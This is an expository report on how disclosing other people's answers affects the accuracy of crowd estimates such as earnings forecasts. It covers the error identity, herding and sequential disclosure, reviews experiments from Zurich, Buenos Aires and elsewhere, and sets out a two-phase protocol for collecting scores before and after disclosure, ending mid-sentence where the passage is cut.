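# Separating private judgment from herding in crowd estimates by collecting scores before and after disclosure

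## Background: why independent scores are worth collecting

A crowd estimate is a single figure, usually the mean or median, computed from many people's answers to the same question. Such estimates can be surprisingly accurate. At a country fair in Plymouth in 1906, about 800 people guessed the weight of a slaughtered ox. The statistician Francis Galton found that their median guess was 1,207 pounds, within 1% of the true weight of 1,198. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) takes from Galton two conditions under which a crowd uncontroversially does better, on average, than its members: individual judgments are largely unbiased, and people make them independently. Many modern crowds don't meet the second condition because participants can see other people's answers before giving their own.

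Estimize, a website founded in 2011, collects forecasts of companies' earnings per share for the coming quarter from financial analysts, students and people who work in the industries concerned. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, describe how the site worked in its early years. Users forecast one after another, and before entering a figure they could open a page showing the company's past earnings, the Wall Street consensus, the current Estimize consensus and the individual forecasts behind it. Suppose a user expected 70 cents, opened the page, saw a consensus of 120 and entered 95. The site would store only the 95, so someone who later averaged the forecasts could not tell whether that figure came from studying the company or from moving a private estimate toward the crowd's consensus.

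The 70 cents is the user's *private judgment*, meaning what a person would estimate without seeing the other participants' answers. Nobody can observe a private judgment directly, so the closest observable measure is an *independent score*, which a person reports before seeing any other participant's score. The two can differ. For example, Estimize awarded points on an exponential scale to encourage aggressive forecasts, and such a scheme may lead forecasters to report something other than what they expect. *Disclosure* means showing participants the others' scores, or a summary such as the mean. A *revised score* is what the same person reports after disclosure, even if it is unchanged.

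*Herding* means moving one's reported score toward other people's scores because one has seen them. It can be sensible, as when a forecaster who knows little moves toward a well-informed crowd, or not, as when a forecaster drops good information to fit in. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that economists use the term in several ways; in their review, a herd exists when everyone acts alike from some point on. Under the definition used here, people who agreed from the start have not herded.

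### What averaging removes

Each person's error is partly individual and partly shared with everyone else. One forecaster may misread a table and another may be gloomy by temperament, but such errors tend to cancel in the average because they point in different directions. If every forecaster relies on the same misleading company announcement, the resulting *shared error* affects every score, and averaging does not remove it.

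Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, give the arithmetic. Suppose that forecasters' errors average zero over many questions and have the same variance, σ². Averaging k forecasts means adding k errors and dividing by k. Squaring the sum produces k squared errors, each worth σ² on average, and k(k − 1) cross-products of one person's error with another's. If the errors are uncorrelated, the cross-products average zero, and dividing by k² leaves an expected squared error of σ²/k. Ten forecasters then have a tenth of the squared error of one. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, each cross-product is worth ρσ² and the result becomes

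σ²/k × [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

As k grows, the crowd's squared error falls toward ρσ². With ρ = 0.5, even a crowd of a million has about half the squared error of one forecaster.

Real correlations can be higher than that. Diebold and his co-authors fitted the formula to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey with about 40 participants in recent decades. They estimated correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 between forecasters' errors on economic growth, and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. Under the fitted formula, at the shortest horizon, the squared error of a five-person average is 84% of one forecaster's for growth and 66% for inflation. Going from five people to fifteen lowers those figures only to about 82% and 61%.

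The formula leaves out bias, the tendency of a whole crowd to err in the same direction across questions. Scott Page, of the University of Michigan, includes it in a version in his lecture slides. In that version, the expected squared error of the mean is the squared average bias, plus the average variance divided by n, plus (n − 1)/n times the average covariance between people's scores. Adding people shrinks only the variance term.

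Herding can turn individual error into shared error. Once other people move toward a mistaken score, their scores contain part of the mistake, and averaging no longer cancels it. Davis-Stober and colleagues say that access to other members' predictions makes predictions more positively correlated.

### The error identity

The formulas above concern expected error over many questions. For a single question with a known answer there is also an exact identity, which machine-learning researchers credit to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) and which Page calls the diversity prediction theorem:

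squared error of the mean = average squared individual error − diversity.

*Diversity* here means the average squared distance of the individual scores from their mean. It does not directly measure differences in the participants' backgrounds.

Suppose five people independently estimate the company's earnings at 70, 85, 100, 120 and 150 cents a share, and the company later reports 100. The mean of their estimates is 105.

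| Independent score | Error (score − 100) | Squared error | Distance from mean (score − 105) | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | −30 | 900 | −35 | 1,225 |
| 85 | −15 | 225 | −20 | 400 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 25 |
| 120 | 20 | 400 | 15 | 225 |
| 150 | 50 | 2,500 | 45 | 2,025 |
| **Average** | **5** | **805** | **0** | **780** |

The average squared individual error is 805 and the diversity is 780. The difference is 25, which is the square of the crowd's 5-cent error.

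The proof is short, and *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives a general version for weighted averages. Each person's error is their score minus the mean, plus the mean minus the truth. Squaring that sum gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero across people, because the mean minus the truth is the same for everybody and the scores' differences from their own mean always average to zero. Only the squares remain. The proof doesn't assume that the scores are independent or unbiased, so the identity holds for any set of numbers, including scores that people have copied from one another. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to probability forecasts, where the truth is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

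Because diversity cannot be negative, the squared error of the mean cannot exceed the average squared error of the individuals. Beating the average member is therefore very weak evidence that a crowd is accurate. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which sports bettors made systematically biased predictions, and found that the crowd still improved on its members but was not particularly accurate.

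In the example, a shared error would leave diversity unchanged. If everyone had trusted the same over-optimistic announcement and scored 20 cents higher, the mean would be 125 and the squared crowd error 625, but diversity would still be 780 because the five scores would be just as spread out. An analyst can compute diversity as soon as the scores come in, but needs the outcome to compute the other two terms. A wide spread of scores doesn't guarantee that their mean is close to the outcome.

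Suppose instead that each of the original scores moves halfway to their mean of 105. Diversity drops from 780 to 195 and the average squared individual error from 805 to 220, while the squared crowd error stays at 25. *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups* (Jayles, Kim and colleagues, 2017) uses the same identity to argue that losing diversity can benefit a group, if we measure the group by how close its individual members are to the truth. The crowd estimate gets worse only if the mean moves further from the truth.

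The identity applies to the mean. The median of the five scores happens to be exactly 100, but its squared error has no equivalent split into these two terms.

### Answering in sequence, or all at once

How the mean shifts depends heavily on when people see one another's scores. When people answer in sequence, each person sees the earlier answers before giving any answer of their own. *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces* (2025) models online ratings this way, with each new rating shifting in proportion to the displayed average, and examines when that average still converges on the true mean of people's independent opinions.

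Suppose the five forecasters answer in order from the lowest private judgment to the highest, and each moves halfway from that judgment to the mean of the scores already posted. The first posts 70. The second, who privately thinks 85, posts 77.5. The remaining three post about 87, 99 and 117, and the final mean is 90. If they answer in the opposite order, starting from 150, the final mean is 123. The private judgments are the same in both cases and average 105, so the difference of 33 cents comes entirely from the order in which the forecasters answered.

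In the low-to-high case, the average squared individual error falls from 805 to about 372, while the squared crowd error rises from 25 to about 100. Da and Huang also report from Estimize that individual forecasts became more accurate while the crowd estimate became less accurate. The last person's private estimate of 150 can't be seen in the posted estimates, which were 70, 77.5, 87, 99 and 117.

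In simultaneous disclosure, by contrast, everyone answers before seeing the same summary. If all five forecasters see the mean of 105 and move halfway toward it, the mean stays at 105, and the order in which they answered has no effect. But people rarely all move the same fraction of the way. If the forecaster at 150 doesn't move while the other four go halfway, the revised mean is 109.5. For this reason, *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (2020) distinguishes averaging the revised estimates from averaging the initial ones. The same contrast in timing underlies *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, where early mistakes can spread through a sequence of voters who never vote independently.

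The extreme case of sequential influence is an *information cascade*, in which people act the same way whatever their own information is, because what they have seen others do outweighs it. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, Ann and then Bob adopt a new product, and Carol sensibly adopts it too, even if her own evidence is against it. Her choice therefore reveals nothing about her evidence, and everyone after her is in the same position. Strict cascades occur mainly when people choose between a few fixed options, because on a continuous scale a person's private information normally still shifts the reported number a little.

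### What "independent" does and does not promise

Scores are called independent because of how the organiser collected them, but their errors may still be correlated. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish causal dependence, where one person's opinion affects another's, from probabilistic dependence, where opinions are merely correlated. In their example, good weather makes every juror see the good in the defendant, so the jurors lean toward acquittal together without having spoken to each other. Forecasters likewise share influences such as news coverage and textbook methods, and according to *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, common information is a frequent source of correlated errors.

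Two competent jurors will often agree because both respond to whether the defendant is guilty, so correlated scores alone do not establish shared error. The same applies to language models. Aitchison and colleagues drew separate forecasts from five models on 113 yes-or-no questions and found that several leading models gave very similar probabilities. The best team of five forecasts used four different models, and the hardest member to replace, Grok 4, ranked only third on its own. The study's measure of similarity compared the models' predictions rather than their errors, and the predictions are similar partly because they are good.

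Collecting scores independently prevents participants from influencing one another's answers, which is one way they come to share errors. It also provides a baseline for comparison with the scores collected after disclosure.

### The two-phase design

In phase one, each participant scores the item without seeing anyone else's score, and the organiser locks that independent score against later changes. Once everyone has answered, the organiser discloses the scores or a summary of them. In phase two, the same people score the item again, with the option of keeping their original figure, and the organiser saves the revised score beside the independent one. A no-disclosure control group also answers twice but never sees anyone else's score, which shows how much people change their answers without disclosure. Existing procedures share much of this structure. Da and Huang's experiment hid the Estimize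 forecasts until a user had entered a blind one, then immediately showed them again and allowed an update. Jayles and colleagues asked for a personal estimate, showed an average of one or three earlier answers and asked again, so their participants revised in sequence. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) puts a discussion between two rounds of estimates. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) applied it to geopolitical forecasts in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*. Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, lists both rounds as anonymous, with feedback on the first before the discussion starts. An expert who changes a figure under that protocol may be responding to a colleague's argument as well as to the other numbers, whereas a design that discloses only scores leaves the arguments out.

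## Decide whether disclosure will harm the estimate

Collecting every score twice takes more of participants' time, which is easiest to justify when disclosure might move the crowd estimate away from the truth. Seeing other people's answers made crowds less accurate in some experiments and more accurate in others. In one well-known experiment that later papers cite as evidence of harm, the crowd's error barely changed.

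### Convergence without improvement

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, split 144 ETH Zurich students into twelve sessions of twelve. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, five times each. In every session, two questions served as a control, with no information disclosed about other people's answers. For two more, the students saw the arithmetic mean of the twelve answers from the previous round. For the last two, they saw all twelve answers from the previous round and a chart of how everyone's answers had moved since the first. Four groups answered each question under each condition, which makes 24 groups per condition.

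Every answer earned 1.40 Swiss francs if it fell within 10% of the truth, 0.70 within 20% and 0.35 within 40%. Agreeing with the others earned nothing, and nobody learned the right answer until after the fifth round. The first-round answers, pooled over all the sessions, looked like this:

| Question | True value | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population density of Switzerland (per km²) | 184 | 2,644 | 132 |
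| Length of the Swiss-Italian border (km) | 734 | 1,959 | 338 |
| Zurich's gain in inhabitants, 2006 | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 |
| Murders in Switzerland, 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 |
| Rapes in Switzerland, 2006 | 639 | 1,017 | 285 |
| Assaults in Switzerland, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 |

Most students guessed too low and a few guessed far too high, so the arithmetic mean was above the truth on every question. It was closer to the truth than the individual first answers in only 21.3% of cases. Lorenz and colleagues therefore divided each answer by the true value and took logarithms, which is equivalent to using the geometric mean as the crowd estimate. On that scale, the mean was closer than the individual answers in 77.1% of cases. They then tracked the squared error of the mean and the diversity of the answers over the five rounds, computing both on the logarithms.

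Their first finding, which they call the social influence effect, is that disclosure sharply reduced diversity without significantly reducing the crowd's error. In the control condition, both stayed almost constant. With disclosure, the crowd's error even declined slightly, mostly when students saw the mean. Two later papers describe this result as worse than it was. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer, 2012) says that the crowd's deviation from the truth increased, although Schweitzer was also an author of the Zurich study. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) says that the students converged to worse answers. The Zurich data show only that disclosure did not significantly improve the crowd's estimate, not that it made the estimate worse.

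The second finding, the range reduction effect, is that disclosure tends to leave the truth nearer the edge of the group's answers or outside them. Lorenz and colleagues sorted each group's twelve answers and found the largest i for which the truth lies between the i-th lowest and the i-th highest. This indicator is 6 if the truth lies between the two middle answers and 0 if it lies outside the whole range. In rounds two to five it was about one unit lower with disclosure than in the control condition, and the drop was larger when students saw the mean than when they saw every answer. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* reports a later experiment, also with groups of twelve, that fits this difference. People followed an average of others' estimates substantially more than the same kind of estimates shown separately.

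The indicator can fall while the crowd estimate stays the same. In the earnings example, the five independent scores run from 70 to 150 cents and the company earns 100. The middle score is exactly right, so the indicator is 3, the maximum for five people. If everyone moves halfway toward the mean of 105, the scores become 87.5, 95, 102.5, 112.5 and 127.5, and the indicator drops to 2. If everyone moves nine-tenths of the way, the scores run from 101.5 to 109.5 and the indicator is 0. The mean stays at 105, so the change doesn't affect a user who wants only the mean. But a user who treats the spread as a guide to the possible error would see a range of 101.5 to 109.5 and rule out the true figure. Lorenz and colleagues also found that the students grew more confident as they converged.

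### Better individuals, much the same crowd

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that the students had benefited from seeing one another's answers, because their individual answers became more accurate, which also raised their earnings. Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, responded for the original team that this gain was to be expected. By the error identity, individual error must fall if diversity shrinks while the crowd's error stays constant.

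Rauhut worried about an outsider who consults a group of experts after they have influenced one another. The experts still disagree somewhat and sound confident, so the outsider assumes the truth lies between their answers. Rauhut called the result "collective tunnel vision".

Both sides are right about the data, and whose point matters more depends on who will use the scores. If each participant will act on their own figure, as when investors manage their own money, the improvement Farrell pointed to matters more. For an organiser who needs a single number, the later rounds in Zurich added almost nothing and removed much of the information in the spread.

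Pilgrim and Becker (2024) tested how general the pattern is in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, using 2,236 trials from six papers, including the Zurich one. Each trial was one group working on one task. Diversity fell in 90% of trials and rose in 9%. Where people exchanged numbers and everyone had the same number of contacts, those who revised were more likely to improve than to get worse, even in trials where the crowd estimate got worse. That advantage disappeared only in networks built around a central member, where people did no better than chance when their group's estimate got worse. Because individuals often improve while the crowd estimate gets worse, an organiser cannot use individual gains to show that disclosure did not harm the crowd estimate.

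### How order gives one person half the weight

The students in Zurich answered simultaneously. Suppose instead that the five forecasters in the earnings example post in turn, from the highest private judgment to the lowest, and each moves halfway to the mean of the earlier reports. Their scores then build up as follows.

| Position | Private judgment | Mean of earlier reports | Reported score | Share of the final mean |
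|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | none | 150 | 49.2% |
| 2 | 120 | 150 | 135 | 16.4% |
| 3 | 100 | 142.5 | 121.3 | 13.1% |
| 4 | 85 | 135.4 | 110.2 | 11.3% |
| 5 | 70 | 129.1 | 99.6 | 10.0% |

The crowd estimate is about 123.2 instead of 105, and its squared error rises from 25 to 538. Individuals also do worse, with an average squared error of 856 against 805 for the independent scores. Of the 513-point increase in the crowd's squared error, 462 points come from lost diversity and 51 from larger individual errors. Farrell's benefit is therefore not guaranteed when people answer in turn.

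The last column shows how much each private judgment contributes to the final mean. The first forecaster's 150 enters every later report, both directly and through the reports in between, so it has almost half the total weight. These shares depend only on position, so a well-informed forecaster who reported last would still get 10%. The first forecaster's share falls slowly as more people are added. With 100 forecasters following the same rule, it would be about 11%, compared with 1% in an ordinary average.

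### A formula for the change in the crowd's error

Pilgrim and Becker give an exact account of how unequal influence changes a crowd estimate. They derive it for people who revise simultaneously, but the algebra requires only that the final mean be a weighted average of the initial scores, which is also true of the sequence above. Let b be the initial bias of the crowd, meaning its mean minus the truth, and let β be the final bias divided by b. Then

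β = 1 + c × (s_d × H − s_e × C) / (2b²).

Here c measures how unequal people's influence is. It is the standard deviation of their shares of influence divided by the average share, so it is zero when everyone counts equally. C is *calibration*, which is minus the correlation between influence and squared error, so it is high when accurate people are influential. H is minus the correlation between influence and squared distance from the crowd's mean, so it is high when people near the mean are influential. Pilgrim and Becker call H "herding", although it describes who is influential and not how far anyone moved. s_e and s_d are the standard deviations of the squared errors and of the squared distances from the mean.

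The bracket compares how close influential people are to the crowd's mean with how close they are to the truth. If the two terms balance, β is 1 and the crowd estimate doesn't move. A larger H term moves the estimate away from the truth, while a larger C term moves it toward the truth but can make it overshoot. The crowd's squared error changes by b²(β² − 1), so it grows when β is above 1 or below −1.

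In the high-to-low sequence, the most influential person is both the least accurate and the furthest from the mean. C is about −0.91, H about −0.77 and c about 0.74. With s_e at 898 and s_d at 744, β is about 4.6, which raises the bias from 5 cents to 23. In the opposite order, starting from 70, β is about −2, so the mean falls from 105 past the true value of 100 to 90, twice as far from it as before.

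An organiser can't use the formula to predict harm, because C and b depend on the true answer, which the organiser doesn't yet know. Pilgrim and Becker couldn't measure C or H in the six datasets either, because they didn't know how much influence each person had. The formula does show that an organiser should ask beforehand whether influence will be unequal and whether it is likely to go to the people who know most.

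### Crowds that start off centre

If the initial crowd estimate is already close to the truth, influence can't improve it much. Many crowds start further away, especially when people estimate quantities whose order of magnitude they don't know. Suppose three people answer 10, 100 and 1,000. Their arithmetic mean is 370 and their geometric mean is 100. If they all see the arithmetic mean and move halfway toward it, they report 190, 235 and 685. The arithmetic mean is still 370, but the geometric mean has risen to about 313. This makes the geometric mean much more accurate if the truth is 300, but much less accurate if it is 100.

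Lorenz and colleagues attribute the slight decline in error in Zurich to this mechanism. The geometric mean of the students' first answers was below the truth on all six questions, and seeing an arithmetic mean that was too high pulled them upward. Mavrodiev and colleagues built the same mechanism into a simulation of 100 agents, in which each agent drifts toward the crowd's arithmetic mean but is also drawn back toward its first opinion. Whether the crowd ended up closer to the truth depended on where it had started, and they conclude that the question of whether social influence helps or harms is "ill-defined" without knowing that starting point.

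A related argument concerns unequal influence. *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, which appeared in 2022 as *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, models the crowd estimate as

ω × (one influential person's score) + (1 − ω) × (the mean of all scores),

where ω runs from 0, for equal influence, to 1, for a dictator. A few enormous guesses can drag the plain mean far from the truth. Giving extra weight to one randomly chosen person often brings the estimate back, because that person is unlikely to be one of the wild guessers. The reanalysis covers 2,885 people in 99 groups and 54 tasks from four experiments, the Zurich one among them. For each task it measures whether a heavily skewed log-normal curve fits the initial estimates better than a symmetric normal curve. Where the log-normal curve fitted better, concentrated influence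 went with smaller errors after revision. Where the normal curve fitted better, equal influence did.

This case for disclosure is weaker than it appears. An organiser who holds skewed independent scores can take their median or geometric mean and remove most of the damage from wild guesses without disclosing anything. Neither measure corrects a crowd that is low as a whole, as the Zurich students were, and an upward pull did help there. But the organiser can count on such a pull only by knowing in advance which way the crowd errs, perhaps from earlier questions of the same kind. Testing for skewness doesn't require the true answer, but it does require a first phase that collects scores before disclosure.

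### Discussion in small groups

The strongest results in favour of influence come from people who talked to one another. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment at a 2015 TEDx event in Buenos Aires, where an audience of 5,180 was asked eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, with 20 seconds for each question. They then formed groups of five to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Finally, they answered all eight again alone.

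The main analysis uses the 280 groups with complete records, or 1,400 people. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 independent scores. People's own revised scores also improved, by 31% on average, as did the crowd estimates computed from them. On the four questions that nobody discussed, a second attempt reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%.

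Navajas and colleagues tried to reproduce the agreed answers by applying seven simple rules to each group's initial numbers, such as taking the median or following the most confident member. The real groups were more accurate than every rule. When the experimenters repeated the procedure with 100 students, the participants gave their highest rating, 7.7 out of 10, to the statement that they had shared arguments and reasoned together. This suggests that the gain came largely from sharing reasons, which a display of bare scores leaves out. In *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*, Gürçay (2015) expressed surprise at the Zurich result given earlier findings. Navajas and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that discussion in an online chat room also makes estimates more accurate.

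Keeping the groups separate also mattered. Discussion reduced diversity within each group but increased it between groups, so errors that developed in one group tended not to spread to the others. Averaging revised scores from people in different groups gave 26% less error than averaging those from the same number of people in one group. An organiser can therefore get the benefits of discussion and keep much of the protection of independence by dividing the crowd into small groups that don't hear one another. The experiment provides little support for showing everyone a single running average.

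### Running displays

Simoiu and colleagues tested that kind of display on 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas, with 1,707 participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. The first saw no earlier answers, the second saw the three most recent, and the third saw three answers from the most confident people so far. The fourth saw the running consensus, which was the median to date for numerical questions and the three most popular choices for multiple-choice ones.

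They scored each crowd by the percentage of individuals in the control condition that its answer beat. The control crowd averaged 66% on numerical questions and 60% on multiple-choice ones. When participants saw the running consensus, these figures fell to 63% and 57%. The other two displays made no significant difference. The damage is clearest for multiple choice, where the consensus crowd got 67% of questions right and the control crowd 72%. For numerical questions the evidence is mixed, because the consensus crowd ranked slightly worse on a typical question but had a lower average relative error, 0.19 compared with 0.22 for the control crowd.

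Early answers explain much of the drop. The first three people to answer a question never saw a display, so it was partly luck whether the crowd started well. When their combined answer was poor, the crowd that saw the running consensus did not recover, even though participants could see how few answers the consensus was based on. Crowds that saw three recent or three confident answers did recover.

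*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, 2013) reports a field experiment that manipulated the ratings users saw on a social news site. A positive early rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Users tended to correct a negative early rating. Because these ratings are opinions with no true value to compare them against, the experiment shows distortion but not a loss of accuracy. Part of the effect came from higher turnout, which a before-and-after comparison of the same people's scores would exclude.

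### Can one model reconcile the findings?

In 2025 Yang and Grenier, in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, proposed that much of the disagreement comes from the timing of answers and the difficulty of questions. Their model covers questions with two possible answers. A person picks the correct one with probability

(1 − w) × I + w × S(x),

where I is the chance of being right alone, w is the weight on social information and x is the share of other people who have chosen correctly. The function S exaggerates majorities. In the version they use, S(x) = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²), so an 80% majority counts as 94%. In the sequential version w starts at zero for the first person and grows along the line. In the synchronous version everyone votes alone, sees the result and votes again with the same w.

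When w is large, the same crowd can settle at two very different levels of accuracy. With I = 0.6 and w = 0.75, the weight that Yang and Grenier use to reproduce one synchronous experiment, the model's equation has two stable solutions, with about 89% of people right or about 19%. Which one a large crowd reaches depends on whether it starts above or below roughly 45%. If everyone votes alone first, about 60% are right at the start and the crowd usually moves toward the higher solution. In a sequence, the crowd starts with a single voter, who is wrong 40% of the time.

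On easy questions, where I is above one half, the model therefore predicts that sequential answering lowers the chance of a correct majority, while moderate synchronous influence raises it. Very strong influence lowers it in both cases. The predictions reverse on questions where most people's first instinct is wrong. Yang and Grenier use the model to reconcile two experiments on easy questions, in which influence helped when answering was synchronous and hurt when it was sequential. The model also reproduces the split between individual and crowd accuracy. In their illustration, influence raises the number of correct people in three groups of three from six to seven, but the gains go to two groups whose majorities were already right, and the third group's majority flips to the wrong answer.

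Data from four experiments partly support this. Yang and Grenier looked at questions that people answering alone got right 40% to 60% of the time. In the three sequential experiments, groups exposed to influence clustered around two levels of accuracy, while independent groups clustered around one. The fourth experiment, which was synchronous, showed no such split, and they attribute this to its having only two rounds. Simoiu and colleagues' multiple-choice result is also consistent with the model, since a running consensus is a form of sequential influence. But Yang and Grenier chose different influence weights for the laboratory, online and synchronous experiments, so the model has so far explained known results better than it has predicted new ones. It also doesn't cover numerical estimates, such as those in the Zurich and Buenos Aires experiments and forecasts on Estimize.

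### When harm is likely

Sequential answers are the clearest warning sign, and an organiser can identify them from the platform's design before collecting any scores. Da and Huang's experiments on Estimize agree with this report's calculation for a five-person sequence. Simultaneous disclosure usually poses little risk if nobody has special influence and only the mean matters.

Early errors matter most when everyone who answers later can see the first few scores. They are more likely when questions are hard or when the keenest participants, who may not be the best informed, answer first. Hiding the scores until a minimum number of people have answered would reduce the risk, although scores given after that would no longer be independent.

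*A few dominant voices* can emerge through seniority, talkativeness or stubbornness as well as position. They help if they are more accurate than the crowd's average, but an organiser seldom has good evidence of that. Disclosing the arithmetic mean also lets anyone shift the figure everyone sees by entering an extreme number. In Zurich, some students entered absurdly large answers to see how far they could move the mean, and Lorenz and colleagues had to delete those answers. A median is much harder to shift this way.

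*Shared error* is the hardest condition to detect because disclosure can hide it without changing the crowd estimate. When an over-optimistic announcement adds 20 cents to all five independent scores, they run from 90 to 170, on both sides of the true 100. If everyone then moves halfway to the mean of 125, the revised scores run from 107.5 to 147.5. The mean is as wrong as before, but every score is now too high, and the revised scores don't show that one forecaster originally gave 90.

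## Collect the scores in two phases

If the organiser had saved those five scores before disclosing their mean, the 90 would still be on record. The rest of the two-phase design is meant to make disclosure the only change before people score again.

### The protocol in order

The organiser first writes down the question, the unit of the answer and the source that will provide the correct answer, and changes none of them until phase two ends. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, collected two rounds of estimates on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef. The facilitator clarified two ambiguous questions between the rounds. This helped people answer, but a changed score on those questions may reflect the new wording rather than the other participants' estimates. A small trial run can catch such problems before phase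 one.

The question should contain no unnecessary numbers. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, found that people who include a figure when they ask for advice gain less from averaging the replies, because the figure introduces shared error. Every group should also use the same response scale in both phases, because the scale's range can affect how far people move their estimates. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, found that people were less likely to move a given distance from a starting number when that distance was close to the most the scale allowed. A slider that permitted changes of up to 25 cents in phase two could make participants look less responsive to the crowd than one that permitted up to 100.

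In phase one, each participant gives an independent score and states their confidence in it. Hemming and colleagues asked participants for a best estimate, lower and upper limits, and how sure they were that the truth lay between the limits, then converted every range to 80% confidence. For example, suppose a forecaster estimates 100 cents and is 60% sure that the truth lies between 85 and 115. Each limit is 15 cents from the estimate. Multiplying 15 by 80/60 gives 20, so the standardised range is 80 to 120 cents.

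Ranges are worth the extra effort because people can respond to a crowd without changing their score. This forecaster might see that everyone else is close to 100, keep their score at 100 and narrow their range to 95–105. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, distinguish revising a best guess from revising the probabilities around it. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* likewise accepts that people may have used advice even when their estimate doesn't change.

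The organiser locks each independent score on submission and should reward accuracy in both phases. Otherwise, participants who know they will get a second attempt have little reason to think hard about the first. Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016), in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, had 52 students answer five multiple-choice questions ten times each. They always paid for the first answer and for one later answer picked at random. A correct answer earned 10 tokens, a wrong one nothing and "I am not sure" 6. Each question had only two substantive options, so a guess earned 5 tokens on average, and students did better by choosing "I am not sure" unless they were more than 60% sure of an answer.

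After disclosure, participants see the same question and their own earlier score, and either enter a new figure or confirm the old one. In the reef study, 45 of the 58 people in the second round changed at least one estimate. The other 13 confirmed that they had reviewed their estimates and wanted to keep them. Without that confirmation, an analyst couldn't tell whether someone had decided to keep their estimates or had never opened the form.

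The organiser also logs what each person's screen displayed and when. For the earnings question, part of the log might look like this:

| Code | Group | Independent score (80% range) | Display | Revised score (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Disclosure | 70 (50–90), Mon 10:12 | Mean of 105 from 5 scores, own included, Wed 09:00 | 88 (73–103), Wed 09:04 |
| F5 | Disclosure | 150 (110–190), Mon 16:40 | Mean of 105 from 5 scores, own included, Wed 11:30 | 150, confirmed (125–175), Wed 11:31 |
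| C3 | Control | 92 (70–114), Tue 08:55 | Own score only, Wed 09:20 | 95 (75–115), Wed 09:23 |

Small details of the display, such as whether the mean includes the person's own score, change the later analysis. The displayed mean of 105 includes F5's own 150, and the other four scores average 93.75. If F5 had moved to 127.5, it would have covered half the distance to the displayed mean but only 40% of the distance to the mean of the other people's scores.

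### Comparison groups

People change their answers on a second attempt even when nobody shows them anything new, because they think longer, hear news or notice a mistake. In the reef study, one participant first estimated 60 crown-of-thorns starfish per two-minute survey tow and later changed the figure to 0.6, explaining that the 60 had been a mistake. An error that large usually puts the first answer far from everyone else's, so correcting it looks like a large move toward the crowd.

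The no-disclosure control group measures how much of this happens anyway, provided its members get the same wording, payment, delay and reminder of their own first score as everyone else. Suppose participants who see the mean of 105 end up, on average, 12 cents closer to it than they started. The control group never sees the mean, but the organiser can still measure how far its members move toward it. If they end up 3 cents closer, disclosure accounts for about 9 of the 12 cents.

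Another useful group sees other people's scores before answering. These participants have no independent scores, so the organiser can't measure how far they moved. But comparing their answers with the disclosure group's revised scores shows whether committing to an answer first changes how people use the crowd's scores. Both groups must see the same figure for the comparison to be fair, so the scores-first group has to wait until phase one is over.

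| Group | Sees before the first score | Sees before the second score | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Nothing | Others' scores | The total change between phases |
| No-disclosure control | Nothing | Own score only | The change that would have happened anyway |
| Scores first | Others' scores | No second score needed | The effect of answering independently first, by comparison with the disclosure group's revised scores |

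The organiser should assign people to these groups at random. If people chose their own group, the least confident might all ask to see the crowd's scores. When participants are scarce, the same people can serve as controls on some questions and see scores on others, as in the Zurich experiment. But someone who learns from one question that they tend to guess low may correct for it on the control questions.

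To find out how disclosure changes a crowd estimate, the organiser needs several separate groups in each condition, many questions, or both. If 500 people in one crowd all see the same misleading mean, their errors are not independent. Their scores provide 500 observations of how individuals respond but only one of how a crowd estimate changes.

### How a first answer changes the second

Phase one might make people stick to the number they have just entered. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, tested how having their own opinion affects people by preventing some of them from forming one. In the first of three experiments, 67 students estimated the calories in 20 foods. The "full-view" group gave an estimate, saw five other people's estimates and then gave a final answer. The "blindfold" group saw six other people's estimates, but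 a letter such as "D" replaced the name of the food, so they had to rely on the numbers alone.

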